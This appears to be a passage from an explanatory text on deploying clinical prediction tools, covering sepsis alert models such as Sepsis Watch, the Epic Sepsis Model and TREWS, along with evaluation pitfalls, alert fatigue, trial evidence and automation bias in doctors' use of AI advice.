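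Good repair work also leaves little evidence. If a call goes smoothly, the hospital's records show an alert followed by treatment, and the software seems to have done everything. WIRED reports that Duke licensed the system to a start-up, so another hospital could buy the model without learning that it also needs nurses with the time and tact to make the calls.

It is also hard to tell how much of any benefit came from the software. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the calls kept sepsis in doctors' minds, regardless of what the alerts contained. A hospital could test this by having nurses call about sepsis just as often without the model and comparing the results.

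Some of the nurses' solutions may have had drawbacks. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software could predict sepsis a median of five hours before it became apparent. Doctors might accept one call a day more easily, but if nurses kept strictly to that schedule, a patient whose alert came just after the call could lose all of that lead time.

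Staff also came up with their own explanations of the software. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched records for keywords, and one doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The Duke team changed its training and documentation after hearing from the nurses and from Elish, an anthropologist the developers had asked to study the project.

### When local data change

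A tool that fits a hospital well can stop fitting when one department changes a procedure. Reinmund and colleagues cite a system that warned of deteriorating patients. While the hospital was introducing it, the laboratory changed the sensitivity of its test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The new results no longer matched the scale the model used.

Changes of this kind can produce very large errors. Many models rescale each input by subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that troponin results in the training data averaged 0.05 nanograms per millilitre, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A patient's result of 0.04 then becomes

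(0.04 − 0.05) / 0.10 = −0.1,

which is close to average. If a new test reports the same concentration as 40 nanograms per litre and nobody converts the units, the result becomes

(40 − 0.05) / 0.10 = 399.5.

When a laboratory changes the unit on its reports, a doctor would probably notice. But the software may show no error message and calculate a risk score from a result that implies an impossible amount of heart damage.

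A smaller change may be harder to notice. If a more sensitive test finds measurable troponin in many healthy patients whose results would previously have read "none detected", their scores may rise slightly without any single result looking wrong.

Other changes come from how staff write notes or from the patients. Amusa and colleagues reviewed prediction models in clinical use and found that models performed inconsistently where hospital units used different note templates. They also describe a sepsis model that staff temporarily switched off after its alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic.

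Tests on stored data easily miss such faults. Developers usually train a model on part of a collection of records and test it on the rest. If all the records date from before the laboratory changed its test, both parts use the old scale and the model passes. If the people who assembled a set of eye photographs kept only the sharp ones, the test cannot show how many patients a dim clinic will turn away. Stored photographs also carry no record of upload times or the distance to the nearest specialist. No archive could have shown how doctors would respond to the phone calls at Duke, because nobody had made any yet.

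Researchers could measure workflow or process once an AI tool is in use, but few do. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) examined 275 publications on diagnostic, predictive and decision support tools and found such measures in only 13.

### Advice that staff cannot follow

A correct output is of little use to staff who lack the means to act on it. Duke used another model to identify patients likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, and case managers discussed the patients on its list. Amusa and colleagues report that staff could offer help to only about a quarter of these patients, because the staff lacked resources and had no clear course of action for the rest.

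*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of software that recommended tests and treatments to doctors in rural Chinese clinics. The doctors often could not follow the advice because their clinics lacked the equipment or drugs. The software was also designed for a slow, standard consultation, but the doctors saw many patients a day and were constantly interrupted.

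Researchers give such clinics little attention. Of the 22 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 18 came from high-income countries. Most of the deployments in Amusa and colleagues' review took place at large academic hospitals. These hospitals have specialists and data teams who can adapt a tool to local work, so a tool that succeeds there may fail in a small clinic.

Doctors in wealthier health systems also complain of poor fit. *Partners in Practice* (Agur Cohen, Heymann and Levkovich, 2025) reports on focus groups in Israel with 40 people, mostly family doctors. One participant said that managers hand doctors new systems without asking what they need, and "then we're the ones who have to make them work". The researchers recruited participants through social media and digital health forums, so the groups may over-represent people with strong views. The complaint still matches what happened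 to the nurses at Duke.

### Explaining a poor fit

Many researchers think tools fit poorly because designers misunderstand the work. On this view, computer science education teaches people to simplify social life until it fits a model, and the tool fails wherever the simplification was wrong. Selbst and colleagues described traps of this kind. The natural remedy is for designers to spend time with staff before building anything.

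Another explanation is that software is too rigid to accommodate the flexibility and ambiguity in how people work, even if designers understand both well. Reinmund and colleagues credit Mark Ackerman with popularizing the name "social-technical gap" for this problem. If he is right, visits to the ward will not be enough, and either the technology or the work has to change.

The difficulties with Sepsis Watch are hard to explain by misunderstanding alone. Duke's own clinicians led the project and consulted nurses and doctors throughout, but they had not foreseen how much persuasion the calls would take or what theories staff would form about the software. The rejected eye images in India are also hard to explain this way. Google had known about the problem since the Thai study, and the developers had deliberately accepted more rejections in return for more reliable diagnoses.

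Rigid technology is also only part of the explanation. In Thailand, the team spared patients unnecessary journeys by changing a referral rule, without changing the software. It could have written that rule at the start if it had known how many images the software would reject and what a burden a trip to a specialist would be for patients.

Reinmund and colleagues accept that both explanations are partly right, but object that they cover only design. Users also create misfit by improvising. For example, if the nurse with the keyword theory had acted on it, she might have dismissed a valid alert because the patient's notes lacked the words she had in mind.

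Yet staff often deviate to make up for something the tool lacks. A nurse who gives more weight to how grey a patient looks than to a low score is not using the tool as its designers intended, but may well have saved the patient. The keyword theory arose because nobody had given the nurse a usable explanation of the software. Improvisation therefore seems to be more a response to gaps left by designers or the technology than an independent cause. It still deserves separate attention because it begins only when people start using the tool, so even a careful designer cannot fully anticipate it. Reinmund and colleagues call their account of the three routes provisional.

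Language models test the argument about rigidity because they accept ordinary speech and can read notes in almost any format. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes research in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory. But when volunteers used chatbots to assess a medical problem, they got worse results than with a Google search because of how they phrased their questions. The volunteers were not patients in a clinic. Still, they could type anything, and this flexibility did not help those who did not know which details mattered. Doctors handle this by asking questions, and developers could train chatbots to do the same.

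## From risk score to alert to treatment: the case of sepsis

Sepsis, the dangerous reaction to infection that Duke's nurses phoned doctors about, is hard to spot early. Its first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common in hospital patients and usually have a less serious cause.

*Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* cites an estimate of 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. Hospitals already record most of the data that a warning system needs, so software that spots sepsis a few hours early looks like a cheap way to save lives.

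### From a score to an antibiotic

Duke built Sepsis Watch for its own hospital, but most hospitals buy their software. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic patient record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and the second in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, health systems with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

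Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. Every 15 minutes, it gives each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 based on data such as age, diagnoses, blood results and nurses' observations. The score is not a probability, so 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Each health system chooses the threshold at which the software sends an alert.

Suppose a woman is recovering from bowel surgery in a hospital with an alert threshold of 14. At 2 p.m. a new blood result raises her score from 11 to 19, and an alert appears on her nurse's screen. The nurse finishes with another patient, examines the woman and phones a doctor. The doctor orders an antibiotic, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The pharmacy sends up the drug, and the nurse gives it at 3:40. The alert has helped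 only if the woman would otherwise have waited longer for treatment.

The benefit shrinks at every step. Of 100 patients with sepsis, the software might flag 60 in advance. Staff might examine 45 of these promptly, and doctors might prescribe antibiotics for 40. If the doctors would have treated 25 of those 40 just as early without any alert, the software has speeded up treatment for 15 patients. (These numbers are invented, but every hospital has its own version of them.)

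### Why most alerts are false

Sepsis is rare enough to cause the same problem as kidney failure did on the invented ward, where most alerts were false alarms. If *p* is again the share of patients who have the outcome, dividing the correct alerts by the false ones separates the effect of the patients from that of the model:

correct alerts / false alerts = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)].

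The first bracket depends on the patients and the second on the model and its threshold. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that 4.1% of the patients they analysed developed sepsis. With the threshold set to give a sensitivity of 0.60, specificity was 0.83. The ratio is therefore

(0.041 / 0.959) × (0.60 / 0.17) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 correct alerts for every 100 false ones. The positive predictive value is 0.15 / 1.15, or about 0.13.

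Among 10,000 such patients, 410 develop sepsis. The software flags 246 of them and misses 164. It also flags about 1,630 (17%) of the 9,590 patients who never develop sepsis. For half of the flagged patients to have sepsis, the software would have to still flag 246 of the 410 but only 2.6% of the patients who never develop it.

### One model in four health systems

Wong and colleagues studied version 2 in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores that the software produced while staff were receiving its alerts. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before switching it on. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The two right-hand columns show the number of scores above the threshold for every one followed by sepsis within four hours, and how far ahead of clinicians the correct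 alerts came. The researchers dated clinicians' recognition of sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value | Evaluations per true case | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 | 3.4 hours |
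| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 | 3.2 hours |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than of those flagged in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differed widely, so a hospital that copied another's could receive far more alerts than it expected or miss far more patients. This is one reason Wong and colleagues want each institution to test the model locally.

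The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing. At Emory, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan, where more patients became septic later in a complicated stay. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. Version 2 predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care is very ill, so patients developing sepsis are harder to distinguish from the rest.

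The long lead times need careful interpretation because they cover only the patients whom the software caught. An alert also counted as correct no matter how long before sepsis it came. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before onset, and some of those may have had nothing to do with the infection that followed.

The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out people who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the software caught about 42% of cases there.

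### Counting patients and counting predictions

At Michigan, about one in eight patients flagged by the software had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only one in 69 scores above the same threshold came within four hours of sepsis. The second figure counts predictions rather than patients, and a typical patient had 93 predictions.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after arriving, and her risk score passes the alert threshold at hours 5, 20, 35 and 58. A per-patient evaluation counts this as one success, because the software flagged her before she became septic. A per-prediction evaluation with an eight-hour window counts one correct alert and three false ones, which is closer to what her nurses experienced.

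Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 hospital visits in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. The software ran silently, so its scores could not influence staff. For the evaluation per patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. If a patient never developed sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay. For the evaluation per prediction, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight.

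The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, so the number of false alerts for every correct one rose from six to 24.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that evaluation per patient overstates the model's performance. It discards false alarms that septic patients set off earlier in their stay. The short visits of other patients also improve the results, because they left little time for false alarms. These visits lasted a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Finally, the method selects scores by counting back from the onset of sepsis, which clinicians cannot do at the bedside.

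Other researchers have found a smaller gap. The AUROC per prediction was 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, and between 0.75 and 0.85 over twelve hours in the four health systems. These institutions had all adjusted the model to their own patients, while Tufts used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Sepsis mostly begins soon after arrival, when scores also tend to be higher, so a model can look better if researchers pool scores from all hours. The figure of 0.62 therefore comes from a demanding test of whether the software can pick out the right patient at a given moment.

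A patient whose score stays above the threshold for three hours generates a dozen predictions, but a hospital would not reasonably send a nurse each time. The 69 evaluations at Michigan count every prediction, so they overstate the number of bedside visits, while the one in eight understates the number of interruptions.

### How version 1 followed the doctors

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model had a more basic fault, because its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic at 2 p.m., the score jumps and triggers an alert at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 4. A study that compares the time of the alert only with the time of formal onset would credit the software with almost two hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected an infection before the alert.

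Researchers can check for this by discarding every score that came after the doctor's first action. Kamran and colleagues did so in 2024, as Mirugwe (2026) recounts in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The model's reported performance fell from 87% to 63% when they used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before a blood culture order. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.47 from the same research for predictions made before treatment, which is slightly worse than chance. The model had partly learned to detect signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

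The Epic sepsis model's warnings often came too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Within a six-hour window, version 1 of the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median lead time was zero minutes.

Version 2 has largely passed the same check. When Wong and colleagues measured it against the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90, only slightly lower than before. It also outperformed version 1 at all four health systems. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they used only scores from before clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. Doctors often order that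 test when they begin to suspect sepsis, so some of the model's apparent predictive ability may still come from their suspicion.

Doctors' decisions also affect the outcome that researchers measure. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used definition, a patient counts as septic only if the record shows both failing organs and a suspected infection. Researchers infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If every doctor overlooks a patient's sepsis, the record shows no sepsis, and an alert counts as a false alarm even though this is the kind of patient who most needs one.

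Hospitals can choose among several definitions of sepsis, and the choice changes the model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 against three of them on 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition the US government uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, and 0.85 for one it uses for public health surveillance. The definition with the highest AUROC also had the fewest cases. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, only 6.8% of flagged patients met that definition, compared with 11.4% for Sepsis-3.

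### Alert fatigue

Staff respond less and less to alerts when most of them prove irrelevant, a problem known as alert fatigue. When a condition is rare, false alerts can so outnumber correct ones that even conscientious staff develop it. If 4% of alerts are correct and each alert is independent, a nurse who answers 20 has a 44% chance of finding no sepsis. If 13% are correct, the chance is 6%.

Alerts with a low positive predictive value can still be worthwhile. If a check takes ten minutes and one in eight flagged patients has sepsis, staff spend 80 minutes for each case they find, which is little time if it saves a life. But many of those patients will already be receiving treatment, so the nurse will learn something new from fewer than one in eight alerts. Staff also need that time to respond to alerts from other systems.

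Alert fatigue can make a more sensitive alert help fewer patients. Suppose the software flags 60 of 100 septic patients at a low threshold, but staff are so tired of false alarms that they act on only half of the alerts and help 30 patients. At a higher threshold, the software flags only 45, but staff act on 80% of the alerts and help 36. A developer who measured only the model's sensitivity would choose the lower threshold.

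Many hospitals reduce the load by silencing repeat alerts about a patient for some hours after the software flags her. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts. It did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Silencing can also hide a correct alert. If a patient sets off a false alarm at hour 5 and begins to develop sepsis at hour 10, an eight-hour silence suppresses the new warning until hour 13. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early false alarms, so those most likely to need a second alert are also more likely to have their alerts silenced. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour silence to their per-prediction evaluation, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

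Wong and colleagues suggest using the score to put patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, or having a bedside nurse, or staff in a team meeting, sort real cases from false ones. Over a whole stay, staff would evaluate only four to eight alerts for each true case. But somebody has to keep looking at a watchlist, and that was a full-time concern for the rapid response nurses at Duke.

### TREWS and its mortality result

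Johns Hopkins University developed a rival called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Scientific American reports that about 2,000 health care providers used it at five sites. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians asked for fewer premature warnings, so at one hospital the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. This made the alerts more credible but gave clinicians less lead time.

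Over two years, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, though only 53% within an hour. Of the evaluated alerts, 38% concerned patients with confirmed sepsis. Sensitivity was 82%. The TREWS and Epic studies counted alerts and defined sepsis differently, so although these figures look far better than Epic's, they do not allow a fair comparison of the two models.

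The best-known result comes from Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), who followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, they focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of about 19%.

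Patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response. Clinicians who confirmed alerts quickly may have had fewer patients to look after or been better at treating sepsis in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of a quick response. They may also have confirmed the most obvious and severe cases first, which would make the benefit look smaller. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

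Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study provides evidence about whether a prompt response helps, but not direct evidence about whether patients do better in a hospital that has TREWS. Mirugwe credits much of the system's success to the clinicians who helped design it, but acknowledges that it also differed from Epic's model in its training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support.

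Comparing a hospital before and after it introduces alerts can also mislead, because staff who are looking out for sepsis may record more mild cases. Dutta and colleagues describe a study of version 1 in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began receiving its alerts. The researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, so extra mild cases could explain part of the fall. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, mortality is 20%. If doctors start recording another 50 mild cases and all of those patients survive, mortality falls to 13%, although the same 20 people have died.

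### What happens when hospitals randomise alerts

Trials that assign alerts at random avoid most of these problems, and their results are mixed. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine learning alerts in four children's emergency departments, which switched them on in random order. The aim was to treat children before they went into septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. Among 1,331 children with suspected sepsis, 39.0% received antibiotics and fluids within an hour when the alerts were on and 38.9% when they were off. The share who went into shock did not change detectably either.

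Alert fatigue does not easily explain this result, because the software sent few alerts and staff called them valuable and unobtrusive. Staff may already have been treating most of these children as fast as they could. The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

Other trials found faster treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one in a Thai hospital, where machine learning alerts raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. In another trial, a hospital alerted emergency staff and a pharmacist at the same time. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Alerting the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the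 prediction, since the drug still has to reach the patient.

Faster or more complete treatment does not always save lives. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, researchers paged staff about patients at risk of missing part of the recommended treatment. The pages raised the share of patients who received all of it from 17.1% to 22.7%, but mortality was 8.4% with the pages and 8.3% without. Cultures found no infection in more than two thirds of the patients, and doctors stopped antibiotics early for about a third. Some of these patients probably did not need the treatment, although cultures can miss infections.

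The largest trial to find a mortality benefit from sepsis alerts used no machine learning. In the SCREEN trial, Arabi and colleagues tested alerts for 60,055 patients on wards in five Saudi hospitals. A simple rule flagged anyone who had at least two of three signs within twelve hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in random order, and staff had a set procedure for responding. Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises medical trials, reports that nurses acknowledged an alert for about 73% of flagged patients on the wards with visible alerts.

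Mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. But after adjustment for changes over time and differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and patients admitted to wards with visible alerts were more likely to have COVID-19 or a weakened immune system. These differences may be why adjustment changed the result so much, but they also mean the estimated benefit depends on the statistical model being right.

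The alerts also appeared to do some harm. After adjustment, the odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher with visible alerts, and the odds of starting dialysis or a similar treatment were 20% higher. Flagged patients on these wards received more antibiotics and fluids, and those without sepsis faced the risks of treatment without its benefit.

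Larger trials of predictive software are under way. Clinical Trials Finder's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* describes one in Maryland that began in February 2026 and is planned to include 150,000 patients. It will test a score for the risk of sepsis in the next four hours alongside another for the risk of sudden deterioration.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to improve sepsis care without interrupting anyone during treatment. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, they randomly assigned 66 emergency doctors to receive either the usual feedback on their sepsis care or rapid feedback from a language model that reviewed patients' records. Compliance with the national treatment protocol was 82.9% with the language model's feedback and 70.1% with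 the usual feedback, according to Clinical Trials Arena. The feedback comes too late to help the patient whose record the model reviewed, but it may improve the doctor's care of later patients.

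## Why a person checking the system often fails to catch its errors

Sepsis software leaves treatment decisions to a nurse or doctor, and hospitals and car companies often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is harder than it looks. She wrote about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators.

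Operators of automated plants mostly had to watch the automation and take over when it failed. People cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge cited research that put the limit at about half an hour. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also become less skilled at it. Yet automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, when taking over requires extra skill. Better automation therefore gives operators less practice for the emergencies that remain, and Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

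She also pointed out that companies often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more information than a person can, or weigh it faster. An operator who could not have made the decision unaided cannot fully check it, and can only judge whether the result looks plausible.

Two of the dangers she described are now commonly called automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias means accepting automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Deskilling means losing an ability because a machine now does the work.

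### When a check does more good than harm

Suppose software gives advice on a yes-or-no decision and a person either accepts or overrides it. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *c* the probability that the person catches wrong advice, and *r* the probability that the person overrides right advice. Without the person, the error rate is *p*. With the person, it is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

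The first term covers wrong advice that the person accepts, and the second covers right advice that the person overrides. The check reduces errors only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*r*.

Take 1,000 decisions with *p* = 0.10, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05. The software gets 100 wrong, and the person catches 50 of them but also overrides 45 of the 900 that were right. That leaves 95 errors, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%. With the same person, the result depends heavily on how good the software is:

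| Error rate of the software alone | Error rate with the check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 5.9% |

At *p* = 0.02, *c* must exceed 49 times *r*. A person who overrides 5% of correct advice would do more harm than good even if they caught every error, because 1,000 cases would include only 20 errors to catch but 49 mistaken overrides. Rarity causes this problem, as it did with sepsis alerts. *c* may also fall as the software improves, since people who rarely see an error stop looking for one.

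The model treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they often are not. If accepting wrong advice does *K* times as much harm as overriding right advice, the condition becomes *Kpc* > (1 − *p*)*r*. In the bottom row of the table, the check is worthwhile if *K* is at least 5. *K* could easily be that high in a hospital if the software might miss a fatal infection and an unnecessary override leads only to a blood test.

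The model also assumes that anyone who catches an error knows the right answer, but a doctor can see that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing what the patient has. Telling staff to be more suspicious will probably raise *r* along with *c*. To raise *c* alone, staff need information that the software lacks or a better way of telling good advice from bad.

### Doctors who accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the model's own error-free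 advice and the other half to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research. Graders who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

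These averages cover all six cases, so the physicians probably did much worse on the three with planted errors. If the group that saw those errors did as well as the other group on its three sound cases, it got only about 62% of the cases with errors right.

That gives rough values for the model. If every planted error concerned the leading diagnosis, *c* was about 0.62. Physicians with error-free advice still got 9.5% of diagnoses wrong, so *r* was about 0.095. In the flawed group, the advice was wrong half the time but the physicians were wrong only 24% of the time, so their judgment helped a great deal. If the same physicians checked a tool that was wrong 10% of the time, however, their error rate would be about 12%, and they would do better to always follow the tool. This estimate is crude because it counts physicians who never opened the flawed advice as having caught its errors, and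 physicians might behave differently with a more accurate tool.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the results cannot show whether it helped. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap may have arisen because the group given flawed advice lacked good advice on three cases, rather than because the bad advice misled them.

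A follow-up trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested the effect of warning physicians about how reliable ChatGPT's advice was. All 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, which again contained serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy score and a traffic light for its advice on each case. The score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

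A warning that appears mainly on wrong advice can raise *c* without raising *r*, which is what a human check most needs. But this warning works only if the other models notice the error. The researchers planted these errors, and language models may be worse at spotting mistakes they would make themselves. If the system shows a green light on such a mistake, a doctor could be less likely to catch it than with no light.

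Specialists who read medical images can also miss a system's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The drop could be quite different in a real clinic, because no patient's health depended on the answers and a product on sale would make far fewer errors.

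Software can also mislead people by failing to mark something. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without its prompts and 39% with them. They seem to have treated an unmarked image as a sign that there was no cancer.

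People also follow advice from other people too readily. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to a machine.

Despite these faults, radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with the usual method, and did 44% less reading. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI. Sánchez suggests that radiologists can easily check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the difference between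 the Swedish results and those of the trials with written cases.

Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, so the doctors had probably not copied the chatbot's assessments, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot altogether.

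### Doctors who reject good advice

A doctor who distrusts all of a system's advice will catch its errors but lose the benefit of its good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez lists the researchers' proposed explanations, including poorly worded prompts and physicians who dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial tested none of them.

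Some of the same researchers then changed how the doctor and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians worked on the same cases with a customized version of GPT-4. The clinician and the model each analysed a case, and the software then listed their points of agreement and disagreement, with a critique of each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone. The model alone did about as well as the clinicians who used it.

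The model's analysis sometimes made clinicians' answers worse. When they answered first and then saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

Asking clinicians to answer first is a natural way to protect their judgment, but their answers can bias the model's analysis if it receives them. Everett and colleagues found that when the model had already received a clinician's answers, its own analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A clinician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model record its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

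Some authors conclude that doctors should stop checking AI in some kinds of care. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA, argues that physicians who oversee AI may make care worse, according to Medical Economics. In the checking model, this can happen once *p* is small enough that even a modest *r* outweighs every error the physician catches. The 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it also supports the essay. But that gap was measured on written cases that already contained the important facts, while a doctor on a ward has to find them by questioning and examining the patient. Everett and colleagues also closed most of the gap by changing the software around the model, without using a better model.

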